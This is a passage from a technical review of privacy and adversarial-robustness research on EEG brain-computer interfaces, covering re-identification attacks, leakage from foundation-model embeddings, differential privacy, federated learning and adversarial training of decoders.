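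Hiding the portraits only partly worked. Seven people recognised Obama, and only five said that they had noticed nothing unusual. The design also makes it hard to attribute the response to recognition. Obama's portrait was sharper than the stranger's, appeared less often and was always in the same corner, and any of these differences might change the EEG. The study also had no comparison group of people who didn't know his face.

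### Why a better guess is not mind reading

In these recognition attacks, the attacker supplies every possible answer, and the EEG shows only that one of them stood out. A P300 looks much the same whether the stimulus is a bank card, a face or a digit, so the attacker learns nothing about an answer that was not on the list. The response also does not reveal why an item stood out, as the results with the bank logos and the second familiar code showed.

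This limit applies to the method rather than to brain recording in general. In *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) note that other researchers have reconstructed the meaning of continuous language from non-invasive recordings. Modestly more accurate guesses can also do harm when there are few possible answers and the information is sensitive. Frank and colleagues give the example of a repressive government looking for people who recognise members of the underground opposition.

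Headset makers could reduce the risk by giving applications only the features they need, such as movement-related rhythms, instead of the raw signal. Martinovic and colleagues noted that this would require more of the headset and limit what outside developers could build. Adding noise to the signal instead would make legitimate applications less accurate. Users could try to concentrate on the wrong images, but they couldn't keep this up through hours of normal use.

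### Recognising the person behind a recording

According to Sun and colleagues, many features of a brain recording come from a person's brain structure, response patterns and long-term physiology, so an analyst may be able to link a recording to that person even after names are removed from the dataset. Re-identification matters most when it links several recordings of the same person. A company could combine a volunteer's sessions to look for signs of depression or epilepsy, which become easier to detect with more data.

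Meng, Jiang and colleagues tested this offline on seven public datasets in *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024, published in a journal in 2023). They trained three networks on one session from each person, and the networks identified the person behind each trial in the other sessions with an average accuracy of 70.01%. The ranges in the table below cover the three networks, and the last column shows the effect of a protective change explained later.

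| Recordings | People | Chance | Identification, original data | Identification, protected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery, two classes | 109 | 0.9% | 24–67% | 6–23% |
| Motor imagery, four classes | 9 | 11% | 67–88% | 16–49% |
| P300 | 8 | 13% | 82–88% | 20–29% |
| Error-related response | 16 | 6% | 57–71% | 14–32% |
| SSVEP | 35 | 3% | 59–98% | 6–28% |
| Seizures in newborns | 14 | 7% | 83–94% | 8–18% |
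| Hospital seizure recordings | 292 | 0.3% | 47–48% | 10–19% |

Some of these figures probably overstate how well the networks would work months later. In both seizure datasets, the "sessions" were parts of one recording session, so the networks may have learned that day's electrode placement. The researchers also left out an eighth dataset, on emotion, where identification reached only 34%.

High identification rates are compatible with Tapal and Bagley's finding that resting EEG makes a poor password, because the tasks differ. Identification means choosing the best match from a closed list known to include the right person, whereas a login system must also reject strangers. A real attacker may not know whether the person is on the list.

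### Gender and experience

Recordings can also contain information about a person's traits. In *Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used recordings from 54 people, 16 of whom had used a BCI before. Three networks inferred gender with 78–82% balanced accuracy and BCI experience with 67–72% (chance is 50%).

The networks were trained on one session and tested on another from the same 54 people, so they could have scored well partly by learning each person's EEG patterns and gender. The test shows that someone with labelled recordings of a group can recover those labels from the group's later, unlabelled recordings, but it doesn't show how well the networks would infer a stranger's gender.

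### Making identity "unlearnable"

The protective change in the seven-dataset study relies on the same weakness as a backdoor, a network's tendency to learn whatever pattern is easiest. A data owner adds a small perturbation δ to each recording, chosen to be strongly associated with the person's identity. A network trained to identify people learns the perturbation instead of the person's real characteristics, and then does badly on recordings where the association is missing. If C is a model of the BCI task, D a model that identifies users, and u the correct user, the owner looks for the δ that minimises

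‖C(x + δ) − C(x)‖² + β · error(D(x + δ), u),

where the first term keeps the task decoder's output nearly unchanged and β sets the balance between the two aims. One version computes a perturbation for every trial, and the other uses one fixed perturbation per person, as in the table above.

Average identification accuracy fell from 70.01% to 21.36% with the trial-by-trial version and to 19.64% with the fixed one. Average task accuracy fell only from 64.67% to about 62%, but some drops were larger. With trial-by-trial perturbations, EEGNet lost almost nine points on the hospital seizure recordings, and ShallowCNN lost 12 on the SSVEP task. Protection also depended on the attacker's model. Against a recurrent network, which processes the signal step by step, the trial-by-trial version reduced identification only from 55% to 48%, while the fixed version reduced it to 26%.

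A related method protected all three kinds of information in the 54-person study. Accuracy in inferring gender and experience fell to 50–51%, and accuracy in identifying people fell from 26–49% to 3–10%. Average task accuracy fell by only 0.30 points.

Wu's laboratory produced both studies, and its later paper, *User-wise Perturbations for User Identity Protection in EEG-Based BCIs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), pointed out that the first study's method had also perturbed the test data. A data owner usually can't do that to an attacker's own recordings. When the researchers left the test data clean, the method protected well in only one of the nine combinations of dataset and network they tried. They then designed four perturbations that change only the training data. These cut average identification accuracy from 76.35% to 9–13% and task accuracy by about 1.3 points. Shifting the signal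 in time weakened the simplest perturbation, random noise specific to each person, but the other three remained effective.

### When the attacker trains on protected data

A fixed perturbation is risky when an attacker has only protected recordings, including several sessions from the same people. Meng and colleagues noted that the perturbation could itself identify a user, because the same waveform would appear in each of that user's sessions.

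In *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (October 2026), Muhaimin and Nagarajan tested this kind of attacker offline on two public datasets, one with nine people and the other with 54. The attacker trained a new model on a protected first session, labeled by person, and then tried to match protected trials from a later session to the right person.

Their defence changes the signal's covariance, which describes how strongly the electrodes' readings rise and fall together. Motor-imagery decoders rely on covariance, but a person's average covariance and the spread of individual trials around it also reveal who they are. The defence moves each person's average towards the group's and makes the spread more similar across people. The researchers calculated these adjustments from the first session and applied them unchanged to the second. The table shows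 results for the strongest of five attackers that used covariance, and for EEGNet, a separate attacker that learned from the signal itself.

| | Nine people | 54 people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of identifying the right person | 11.1% | 1.9% |
| Covariance attacker, no defence | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Covariance attacker, standard alignment | 69.0% | 48.4% |
| Covariance attacker, new defence | 15.6% | 9.9% |
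| EEGNet attacker, no defence | 94.4% | 79.1% |
| EEGNet attacker, new defence | 83.3% | 38.1% |
| Accuracy on the movement task, before → after | 71.9% → 64.9% | 65.1% → 63.0% |

The new defence worked well against covariance attackers, although 9.9% identification accuracy is still five times chance for 54 people. Standard alignment, a transfer-learning step similar to the one in the previous section, leaves differences in spread and gave much weaker protection. Task accuracy on the nine-person dataset fell by seven points, or nearly nine compared with the recording before filtering.

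EEGNet still identified the right person in 83% of protected trials in the smaller group. When Muhaimin and Nagarajan reproduced the older perturbation, EEGNet's identification rate fell from 68.7% to 8.5%, but the best covariance attacker's rate stayed at 90.8%. Each defence hides identity from one family of models but not from the other. It is still unknown whether a single release can resist both.

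Differential privacy can in principle give a stronger guarantee, because it adds enough random noise to put a mathematical limit on what a release reveals about any one record. But in the nine-person test, movement decoding with standard versions was only 29–36% accurate (chance is 25%), and attackers still identified 22–34% of trials correctly.

The evidence does not support relying on these changes for long-term protection. The October attackers did not know the details of the defence, and attackers who did might do better. Nobody can recall a dataset once others have downloaded it, so its protection also has to withstand identification methods developed later.

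### Why weak evidence grows

An attacker with a whole session can average its trials, as a speller does with repeated flashes. Averaging N independent trials reduces random noise from σ to σ/√N but leaves a small, consistent sign of identity unchanged. If each trial points to the right one of two people 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 independent trials would be right about 98% of the time.

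Muhaimin and Nagarajan measured how pooling trials affects identification from unprotected recordings by comparing the average of several trials with a template for each person. Accuracy rose from 88.3% with one trial to 100% with 50 in the nine-person dataset, and from 82.5% to 90.7% in the larger dataset when they used every trial. Pooling can't correct a consistent mistake, however, and majority voting levelled off at 88.9% on the smaller dataset, or eight of the nine people, because most of the ninth person's trials were matched to someone else.

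A defence could therefore look adequate on single trials and fail on a session. Theirs did not fail this way against covariance attackers. With protected data, no pooling method beat chance by more than two points, however many trials it used. Each person's remaining signal varied around the group average, so averaging more trials moved the result towards the group instead of the individual. They did not run the pooling test with EEGNet, the attacker that had kept most of its accuracy on single trials.

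## Private information in trained models

To reduce the risk of re-identification, a hospital or company could keep its recordings private and share only a trained model or only the model's embeddings. People can't read brain waves from an embedding, but it can still contain much of the recording's sensitive information.

Decoders can retain private information because training penalises wrong answers on the task but usually doesn't penalise keeping other information. Pre-training makes this worse, because a model that learns by filling in hidden stretches of signal does better if it keeps whatever helps to predict them, including features that distinguish one person's EEG from another's.

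*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested whether 63 standard EEG measurements, such as the power in a frequency band, could be recovered from three foundation models after fine-tuning for five clinical tasks. In 847 of the 945 combinations of model, task and measurement, a linear formula could estimate the measurement from the model's internal representation. Erasing the measurement from the representation clearly hurt performance on the task in 648 of those combinations. In the other 199, the representation contained information that the task did not clearly need.

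### Four kinds of leak

| Attack | What the attacker learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | A property of the person or the moment, such as gender or sleep stage | Who the person is |
| Membership inference | Whether someone's data helped to train the model | What those data contain |
| Identity linkage | Which person on a known list produced an embedding | The identity of anyone not on the list |
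| Reconstruction | An approximation of the recording itself | Whatever the approximation blurs |

Membership in the training data can be sensitive on its own. If a developer trained a model only on data from an epilepsy clinic's patients, an attacker who learns that someone's data was included also learns their probable diagnosis. Reconstructing the training data is potentially the most damaging attack, because the attacker could then run any other analysis on it.

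### Identity inside an emotion decoder

In July 2026, Bindra tested identity linkage offline on SEED-IV, a public dataset of 15 people who each attended three sessions. The decoder had to recognise four emotions from 310 numbers per window of EEG, one for each of five frequency bands at each of 62 electrodes.

Bindra trained the emotion network on the first two sessions. Four simpler models, called probes, then learned to identify the person from the network's embeddings. On the third session, the best probe identified the right person for 48.1% of windows, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Because the test came from a separate session, the probes could not have relied on similarities between neighbouring windows.

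As a control, Bindra retrained the probes on shuffled identity labels. The scores of all four fell to 6.6–6.7%, so the earlier high scores did not come from a flaw in the set-up. Bindra also tried to remove identity information from the embeddings by deleting the 12 directions that best separated the 15 people.

| Probe | Original embeddings | Shuffled labels | After removing 12 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
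| Linear | 48% | 7% | 30% |
| Small neural network | 43% | 7% | 32% |
| Random forest | 37% | 7% | 34% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35% | 7% | 26% |

The removal did not worsen emotion recognition, but it cut the linear probe's score by 18 points and the random forest's by only three. A developer who checked only the linear probe would have overestimated the protection.

Bindra calls the result directional evidence because it rests on three training runs. The attacker had labelled embeddings from all 15 people, so the test doesn't show that anyone could identify a stranger. The test also didn't measure how well the probes could identify people from the 310 input numbers, so it is unclear whether the emotion network discarded some identity information or simply passed it on.

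### Spectral features of people the decoder had never seen

*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) reports a wider offline audit of three open foundation models (BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT). The simulated attacker can see embeddings that a service has released or stored, but not the recordings behind them, and has other EEG recordings on which to train a decoder.

That decoder tries to recover the recording's spectrum, which describes how its power is spread over frequencies. Tai scored it by

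gain = corr(A, g(E)) − max corr(A, g(C)),

where A is the true spectrum, g(E) is the decoder's estimate from the embeddings E, and C stands for random or shuffled embeddings. A gain of zero means that the real embeddings were no more useful than meaningless ones. In the main test, the decoder learned from 13 people and Tai scored it on seven others.

| Model and data | Gain, same people | Gain, new people (95% interval) |
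|---|---|---|
| BIOT, movement tasks | 0.75 | 0.40 (0.31–0.49) |
| LaBraM, movement tasks | 0.49 | 0.28 (0.17–0.39) |
| EEGPT, movement tasks | 0.55 | 0.39 (0.28–0.49) |
| LaBraM, children's hospital recordings | 0.60 | 0.42 (0.37–0.46) |
| LaBraM, sleep recordings, 13 people | 0.48 | 0.45 (0.39–0.51) |

The gains on new people are well above zero, but a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation, so the attacker gets only a rough outline of the spectrum. The intervals come from five random splits of small groups, and Tai treats them as checks on stability, not as estimates for the wider population.

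Tai also trained a decoder on one model's embeddings and applied it to another's, using a linear formula to translate between the two. This worked in all six directions, with average gains of 0.24 to 0.44. The weakest lower bound was 0.081, for the transfer from EEGPT to LaBraM. Apparently the three models store spectral information in similar ways, despite their different designs and training data. The practical threat is limited because fitting the translation requires embeddings of the same recordings from both models, and an attacker who has those recordings could usually train a decoder on the target model directly.

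Tai also tested whether LaBraM embeddings reveal sleep stage, a more concrete label than a spectrum. A simple classifier recognised five sleep stages with 51% balanced accuracy from the embeddings of people outside the decoder's training data, compared with 20% for guessing. Adding random noise about as large as the embeddings' natural variation lowered this only to 49%.

### Why separate tests gave different verdicts

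Tai ran the other standard privacy tests on the same models, and taken alone they pointed in different directions.

Tai's membership test covered only the small output layer trained on top of each frozen encoder. The results looked reassuring, with an AUC ranging from 0.50 to 0.70. The AUC is the probability that an attack gives a higher score to a random training example than to a random outside example, so 0.5 is guessing. Tai did not test whether an attacker could detect who contributed to pre-training, and left that for later work.

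In identity-linkage tests, an attacker with reference embeddings from the same 20 people could match a new embedding to the right person 95% of the time for BIOT, 76% for LaBraM and 47% for EEGPT, where chance is 5%. On the sleep recordings of 13 people, the rate was only 20%. The windows in each test came from the same recording run, so the high rates may partly reflect that day's electrode placement. Tai does not claim to identify people missing from the reference set, since there is nothing to match them to.

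Tai did not try to reconstruct a waveform from an embedding and does not claim that anyone can. Tai checked only that neighbouring stretches of raw signal were not near-copies of each other, which rules out one trivial explanation of the other results.

Noise separates these outcomes further. Under a simplified model in which the spectrum is spread over the embedding with strength α, adding random noise of size σ leaves a correlation of

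1 / √(1 + σ²/α)

between the true and decoded spectrum. This declines gradually. Identity linkage can fail much sooner, because the attacker has to pick the closest of several people, and the noise only has to push an embedding nearer to the wrong one. In the BIOT test, strong noise lowered identity linkage from 92% to 26%, while the spectral gain fell from 0.84 to 0.35. A developer who measured only linkage might think the problem mostly solved.

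Tai combines the tests into one score by subtracting the larger of the membership and identity results from the attribute result, and recommends blocking a release when the score is positive. The score was positive in all eight settings, but it is less informative than the separate results because it mixes correlations with AUC values, which have different units, and sets the identity term to zero whenever the test uses new people.

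### Membership in heart-signal models

Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested whether an attacker could identify people whose data were used in pre-training, but they used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart, rather than neural recordings. They pre-trained four kinds of encoder on each of five public datasets. The attacker averaged the embeddings of each person's recordings and measured how close the average was to the embeddings of known participants.

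The attack separated participants from outsiders perfectly (AUC 1.0) on two of the five datasets when tested on two contrastive encoders, which learn by matching altered copies of the same signal. On the other three datasets, its AUC with the same encoders was 0.66 to 0.75. With two encoders that learned by filling in hidden parts of the signal, as most EEG foundation models do, its AUC was 0.51 to 0.75 across all five datasets.

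These figures probably overstate how much the encoders remember about individuals. All the outsiders came from other datasets, so the attack could succeed by recognising a recording device or a type of patient, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The study has no control encoder trained on neither group, which would have shown how much of the separation did not come from training.

Wang and colleagues attribute the strongest leakage to small groups of participants, but that can't be the whole explanation. The dataset with the fewest recordings had only about seven, judging by its hours of signal, and the contrastive encoders' AUC on it was 0.68–0.75.

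Hiding the embeddings may not stop the attack. Against one gap-filling encoder, the attack worked better with the reconstruction error, a single number that a service might return as a measure of signal quality. On one dataset, it reached an AUC of 0.94 with the reconstruction error and 0.75 with the embeddings.

### Differential privacy in training

Differential privacy addresses membership directly. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

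P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε measures privacy loss, not the perturbation budget of earlier sections. A small ε means the trained model would look much the same whether or not a given record was included. At ε = 1, including the record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to about 2.7, plus the very small allowance δ. At ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so the formal guarantee is weak.

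The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how far any one training example can move the model at each step, then adds random noise and keeps a running total of the privacy loss. Tai used DP-SGD to train the output layer that classified LaBraM embeddings as sleep or waking. The table shows results on people outside the training data.

| Privacy setting | Balanced accuracy | Advantage over meaningless embeddings | Membership AUC |
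|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 40 points | 0.51 |
| ε = 8 | 91% | 40 points | 0.52 |
| ε = 4 | 91% | 40 points | 0.52 |
| ε = 1 | 64% | 12 points | 0.50 |

Tai correctly concludes that no setting stopped the attribute leak while keeping the decoder useful. This result was almost unavoidable because the "private" attribute, whether the person was asleep, was also the label that the output layer was learning to predict. Any setting that hid it would also ruin the task.

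Differential privacy also does not stop a model from learning patterns that people share. Brain activity during sleep is similar enough from person to person for a decoder to work on people whose data it was not trained on. The encoder was also frozen, so training the output layer with DP-SGD did not change the encoder's embeddings.

A privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Tai limited the influence of each window of EEG, so for a person who contributes 20 windows, the standard bound on ε is 20 times larger than for one window. Sadiq and Toorani (2026), in *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, treated each patient as one record and added noise to a table of EEG features before release. They found that the type and amount of noise strongly affected how useful the data remained, especially with few patients and uneven classes. They did not test the protected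 features against re-identification or membership attacks.

### Federated learning

Federated learning avoids pooling the recordings at all. In the version that Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, built for EEG decoders, each person's device or institution trains a copy of the model on its own data and uploads only the parameters. A trusted server, such as a hospital, averages them:

θ = Σ (nₖ / N) θₖ,

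where θₖ are the parameters from participant k, nₖ is that participant's number of trials and N is the total. The server sends the average back, and the cycle repeats. SAFE also trains the decoder to resist adversarial perturbations, which the next section takes up.

The uploads can still reveal the data behind them. Suppose one layer of a network computes Wx + b from a single trial x. The gradient for W is then g·xᵀ, where g is a list of error signals, so every row is a scaled copy of the trial. Training on many trials mixes these copies, and repeated local steps obscure them further, so recovery is harder but not necessarily impossible. Security researchers call the recovery of data from such updates gradient inversion.

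Most of the evidence on gradient inversion comes from outside EEG. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that some attacks became much weaker without strong assumptions, and that a suitable combination of defences weakened the attacks even when those assumptions held. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), newer attacks use generative models to fill in missing detail, handle large batches and combine information leaked over several training rounds. Sun and colleagues add that shared parameters and gradients can also expose membership and personal attributes, so an attacker may not need to reconstruct a waveform.

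Several measures limit the information available to the server. Jia and colleagues keep the averages and spreads of each participant's signals on the device, because an attacker could use them to work back towards the raw data. Secure aggregation uses cryptography so that the server can read only the combined update, not individual ones. Sadiq and Toorani describe this approach and an earlier epilepsy study in which Luo and colleagues added noise to each participant's parameters before the server combined them.

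Secure aggregation and local storage protect people during training, but the trained model still turns each new recording into an embedding. Anyone who obtains those embeddings can apply the same kinds of probes that Bindra and Tai used.

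## Defences that make decoders harder to fool

Shielding and secure links can keep a false signal away from the decoder. Other defences limit the harm from a small perturbation that does reach the decoder's input. The main one is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the decoder throughout training and corrects its errors. All the results below come from offline tests, nearly all on small networks.

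### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average error on recorded trials small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the error small even after an attacker has altered every trial as harmfully as the budget allows:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δ(c,t)| ≤ ε for every channel and time point.

Here θ stands for the decoder's parameters, y is the correct label, L is the error and E is the average over the training trials. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it. With the cheapest approximation, one training step goes like this:

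1. The program takes a small batch of labelled trials.
2. It holds the parameters fixed and computes how the error changes with each number in each trial.
3. It moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the error, and leaves the label alone.
4. It holds the altered trials fixed and computes how the error changes with each parameter.
5. It moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

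The next batch gets new perturbations, computed against the updated parameters. The single move in the third step is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller moves within the same budget, which usually finds a more damaging perturbation but takes much more computing.

### The price in clean accuracy

A decoder that computes a weighted sum illustrates the drawback of this protection. Suppose its score is s = Σwᵢxᵢ and the correct answer y is +1 or −1. The decoder is right when y·s is above zero. Changing each input by at most ε can lower y·s by up to ε Σ|wᵢ|. Adversarial training therefore pushes the decoder to be right by a margin larger than ε Σ|wᵢ|, which penalises large total absolute weight and favours a few strong cues over many faint ones.

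EEG decoders often depend on faint cues. In an artificial example, a trial consists of 5,632 independent numbers, each with random noise of standard deviation 1 and an average of +0.02 for one movement and −0.02 for the other. A single number is almost useless, but the sum of all of them identifies the movement 93% of the time. An attacker who can change each number by 0.02 can erase the difference between the movements, and no training can recover it. The decoder must then use stronger cues or lose accuracy, and if it ignores the faint cues, it also does worse when nobody is attacking.

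Jia and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy from adversarial training in their study of SAFE, published in January 2026. They trained EEGNet with and without it on five datasets and tested each version on people it had not been trained on. The table gives balanced accuracy on clean trials, and the last column is for SAFE itself, which adds two other techniques described below.

| Task | Chance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | SAFE |
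|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six imagined movements, 10 people | 17% | 38.9% | 29.3% | 41.9% |
| Four imagined movements, 9 people | 25% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.5% |
| Two imagined movements, 14 people | 50% | 77.5% | 74.9% | 78.1% |
| Event-related responses, 10 people | 50% | 80.8% | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Event-related responses, 8 people with ALS | 50% | 70.8% | 69.6% | 71.5% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by nearly ten points on the hardest task and by one to three points on three others. Accuracy hardly changed on the four-movement task.

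Adversarial training sometimes improves accuracy on clean trials. In the federated version of the first event-related task, it raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. A likely reason is that EEG datasets are small, so the perturbed trials act as extra examples and discourage the network from fitting chance features of a few recordings. However, *Enhancing EEG Signal Classifier Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that a network can also overfit to the adversarial examples and perform worse.

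More elaborate versions of adversarial training have not clearly helped. *Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compared five kinds of adversarial training on three large EEG datasets and three networks. The plain version was promising, but the extra terms that help image classifiers did not carry over well to EEG.

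### Bringing different people's recordings together

Some of the lost accuracy may come from differences between people. Adversarial training trains the decoder to give the same answer throughout a small region around each trial. If one person's left-hand trials resemble another's right-hand trials, those regions overlap, and the decoder can't give the correct answer throughout both.

Data alignment reduces the differences before training starts. The usual method is Euclidean alignment, which Jiang and colleagues' backdoor survived. It multiplies each trial by R̄^(−1/2), where R̄ is the person's average covariance matrix. The average covariance matrix of the aligned trials is the identity matrix, so on average every channel has the same power and no two channels are correlated. The method needs no labels, but it does need some trials from each new user, so a live system would have to estimate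 R̄ from the trials it had recorded so far.

Alignment also rescales adversarial perturbations. If an attacker adds δ to the recording before alignment, the decoder receives it as R̄^(−1/2) δ, which is larger wherever that person's EEG is weak. A perturbation budget measured on aligned data therefore doesn't translate directly into microvolts at the electrode.

Alignment-based adversarial training (ABAT), from Wu's laboratory, aligns each person's trials and then trains the decoder on perturbed copies of them. In tests on five motor-imagery and event-related datasets with EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN, the researchers reported that ABAT made decoders more accurate on clean trials and more robust. According to the laboratory's review, *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), alignment is essential for improving accuracy and robustness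 together, and data augmentation (extra training trials made by modifying real ones) improves both further. Chen, Jia and Wu (2025) also based their comparison of defences on alignment in *Data alignment based adversarial defense benchmark for EEG-based BCIs*.

The gain in clean accuracy probably comes from the alignment. In the review's account, alignment improves accuracy on ordinary trials and adversarial training then adds robustness. The SAFE results support this, because Jia and colleagues aligned each person's data for every method they compared, and adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets. A developer who already uses alignment should therefore expect to lose some clean accuracy in exchange for robustness.

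### What SAFE adds

SAFE combines adversarial training with federated learning and two other techniques. One changes batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and spread. Networks normally fix those values during training, but SAFE recomputes them from each small batch of trials, including during use, so that the rescaling adapts to the current person.

The other technique perturbs the decoder's parameters as well as its inputs:

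min_θ max_ν L(θ + ν),

where ν is a small change to the parameters, limited in proportion to their size. At each step, the program finds a change ν that makes the error worse, works out the correction at that point, and then removes ν. This steers training towards parameters that could shift a little without much effect on the error.

Jia and colleagues compared SAFE with 14 other methods, seven that pooled everyone's data in one place and seven that used federated learning. They tested all 15 against five attacks. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks that needs no tuning, used full knowledge of the model. RayS used only the decoder's final label, and Square used its scores. The developers trained SAFE with FGSM alone, so the other four attacks tested whether its robustness extended beyond the attack used in training.

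SAFE had the highest average accuracy on clean trials in all five datasets and the highest overall under attack. To see which of its parts mattered, Jia and colleagues added them one at a time on two datasets. The table gives average balanced accuracy on clean trials, under white-box attack and under black-box attack.

| Parts included | Six movements: clean | White-box | Black-box | Event-related: clean | White-box | Black-box |
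|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 10% | 26% | 77% | 67% | 70% |
| Adversarial training | 26% | 20% | 26% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Normalisation | 42% | 13% | 41% | 81% | 71% | 79% |
| Both | 41% | 25% | 40% | 80% | 74% | 80% |
| Both, with parameter perturbation | 42% | 28% | 41% | 82% | 75% | 80% |

On the six-movement task, adversarial training alone doubled accuracy under white-box attack but lowered accuracy on clean trials by nine points. Adding normalisation reduced that loss to less than two points. Differences between people seem to cause a large part of the loss, and Euclidean alignment had not removed all of them.

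Protection against a fully informed (white-box) attacker remains partial. Under such an attack, SAFE scored 28% on the six-movement task, where chance is 17%, losing a third of its clean accuracy. On the event-related task it lost less than seven percentage points. Jia and colleagues describe the losses of adversarially trained decoders under white-box attack as minor, which fits the event-related task much better than the six-movement task.

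Normalisation accounts for nearly all of the protection against black-box attacks. With normalisation and no adversarial training, the decoder lost only about one point on the six-movement task. But in these tests the decoder always processed eight trials together, and its output for each one depended partly on the other seven. A person using a BCI produces one trial at a time, so a live version would have to wait for more trials or reuse earlier ones, and Jia and colleagues did not test either option.

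### Decoders compressed for small devices

A headset or implant has little memory and power, so engineers often compress a decoder before installing it. They may store each parameter as one of 256 values instead of a 32-bit number, or delete the smallest parameters. Rounding might help against attacks, since it could erase a tiny change to the input.

*AERIAL*, a September 2026 study by Rehman and Shafique, found that it doesn't. They used the nine-person, four-movement dataset, training each decoder on one session and testing it on another. They attacked each compressed model using PGD with full access to the model.

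| Decoder | Version | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 32-bit | 57% | 23% |
| | 8-bit, rounded after training | 57% | 23% |
| | 8-bit, trained with rounding | 57% | 23% |
| | Half the parameters removed | 58% | 24% |
| | 70% of the parameters removed | 26% | 24% |
| ShallowConvNet | 32-bit | 58% | 42% |
| | 8-bit, rounded after training | 58% | 42% |
| | Half the parameters removed | 57% | 42% |

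The most heavily pruned EEGNet was already close to chance before the attack, and lost only two points under it. Judged by the size of this drop alone, it would have looked like the most robust decoder in the study.

Rounding can make a decoder look more robust than it is, a problem called gradient masking. The rounded decoder's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attack no direction to follow. Rehman and Shafique therefore attacked a smooth approximation of the rounded model. They also prepared perturbations on the 32-bit EEGNet and applied them to the 8-bit versions, whose accuracy again fell to 23%. In a pilot test, giving the attack five times as many steps did not lower accuracy any further.

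Compression did change how well attacks carried over from one version to another. Rehman and Shafique measured this with

transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under the transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under a direct attack).

An efficiency of 1 means that a perturbation computed on another model does as much damage as one computed on the target. Perturbations computed on the 32-bit models had an efficiency of 0.99 for EEGNet and 0.98 for ShallowConvNet against the 8-bit versions, and 0.96 and 0.90 against the half-pruned versions. The drop appeared in all nine people, but an attacker with a copy of the original decoder would still do at least nine-tenths of the damage.

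ShallowConvNet held up far better than EEGNet at the same clean accuracy, so the choice of network mattered much more here than its precision. That advantage may not be general, because in Zhang and Wu's white-box test on the same nine people, a shallow network of this type fell to 17% accuracy, almost as low as EEGNet.

Rehman and Shafique also ran the 8-bit decoders on a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin Nano. The outputs matched the simulated ones 95–98% of the time, both with and without the attack. Switching to 8 bits made ShallowConvNet 26% faster, but EEGNet took about twice as long, apparently because part of it still ran in 32-bit arithmetic and the device had to convert between formats.

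### A lightweight network with improbable scores

In June, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) proposed in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* that a small network could resist attacks by design. They argue that a network with fewer parameters is less likely to fit the noise-like patterns that attackers exploit. Their network takes spectrogram images of the EEG as input, and the final decision averages the outputs of ten separately trained copies. They used data from the nine-person motor-imagery set and from 15 patients treated for depression.

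In the first comparison, the new network scored 88% on clean trials and 73% under FGSM, while EEGNet fell from 42% to 5% and DeepConvNet from 48% to 6%. But in tests that varied the size of the perturbation, the new network scored between 99.9% and 100% under attack, well above its clean score. DeepConvNet also scored higher under attack, reaching 99% at the smallest perturbation size compared with 48% on clean trials.

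An attack should lower a decoder's accuracy, but Chowdhury and Hossain's doubled it. They acknowledge that the scores "may appear unusually strong" and credit the spectrograms, consistent training and the averaging of ten copies. None of these explains why perturbed trials would be easier to decode than clean ones. One possible cause is that FGSM uses the correct label to choose the perturbation, so a network trained on perturbed examples could learn to read the label from the perturbation. The paper lists adversarial training among its keywords but leaves it to future work in the conclusion, so it is unclear whether the network was trained this way.

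The tests were also narrow. Chowdhury and Hossain name PGD as one of their two attacks but report results only for FGSM, and they leave black-box and transfer attacks to later research. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a study of seizure detectors, notes in its limitations section that FGSM gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. The bound may be close for an undefended decoder. In Rehman and Shafique's tests, PGD lowered the 32-bit EEGNet's accuracy by less than one point more than FGSM did. Testing only with FGSM is a bigger problem for a defended decoder, because a defence can weaken a one-step attack like FGSM but leave the decoder open to a many-step attack like PGD.

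### Detecting the attack instead

Another approach adds a detector that checks whether each trial looks genuine, without changing the decoder. A perturbed trial may look much like a real one when plotted but still produce unusual activity inside the network. Wu and colleagues report that, in research on medical images, decoders could be easier to fool than ordinary image classifiers, but the attacks were also easy to detect.

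*Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Chen and Wu, 2022) was the first study to try detecting adversarial attacks in EEG data. Its detectors could identify both white-box and black-box attacks, but black-box attacks were harder to detect. This is a problem because an outsider is more likely to have black-box access.

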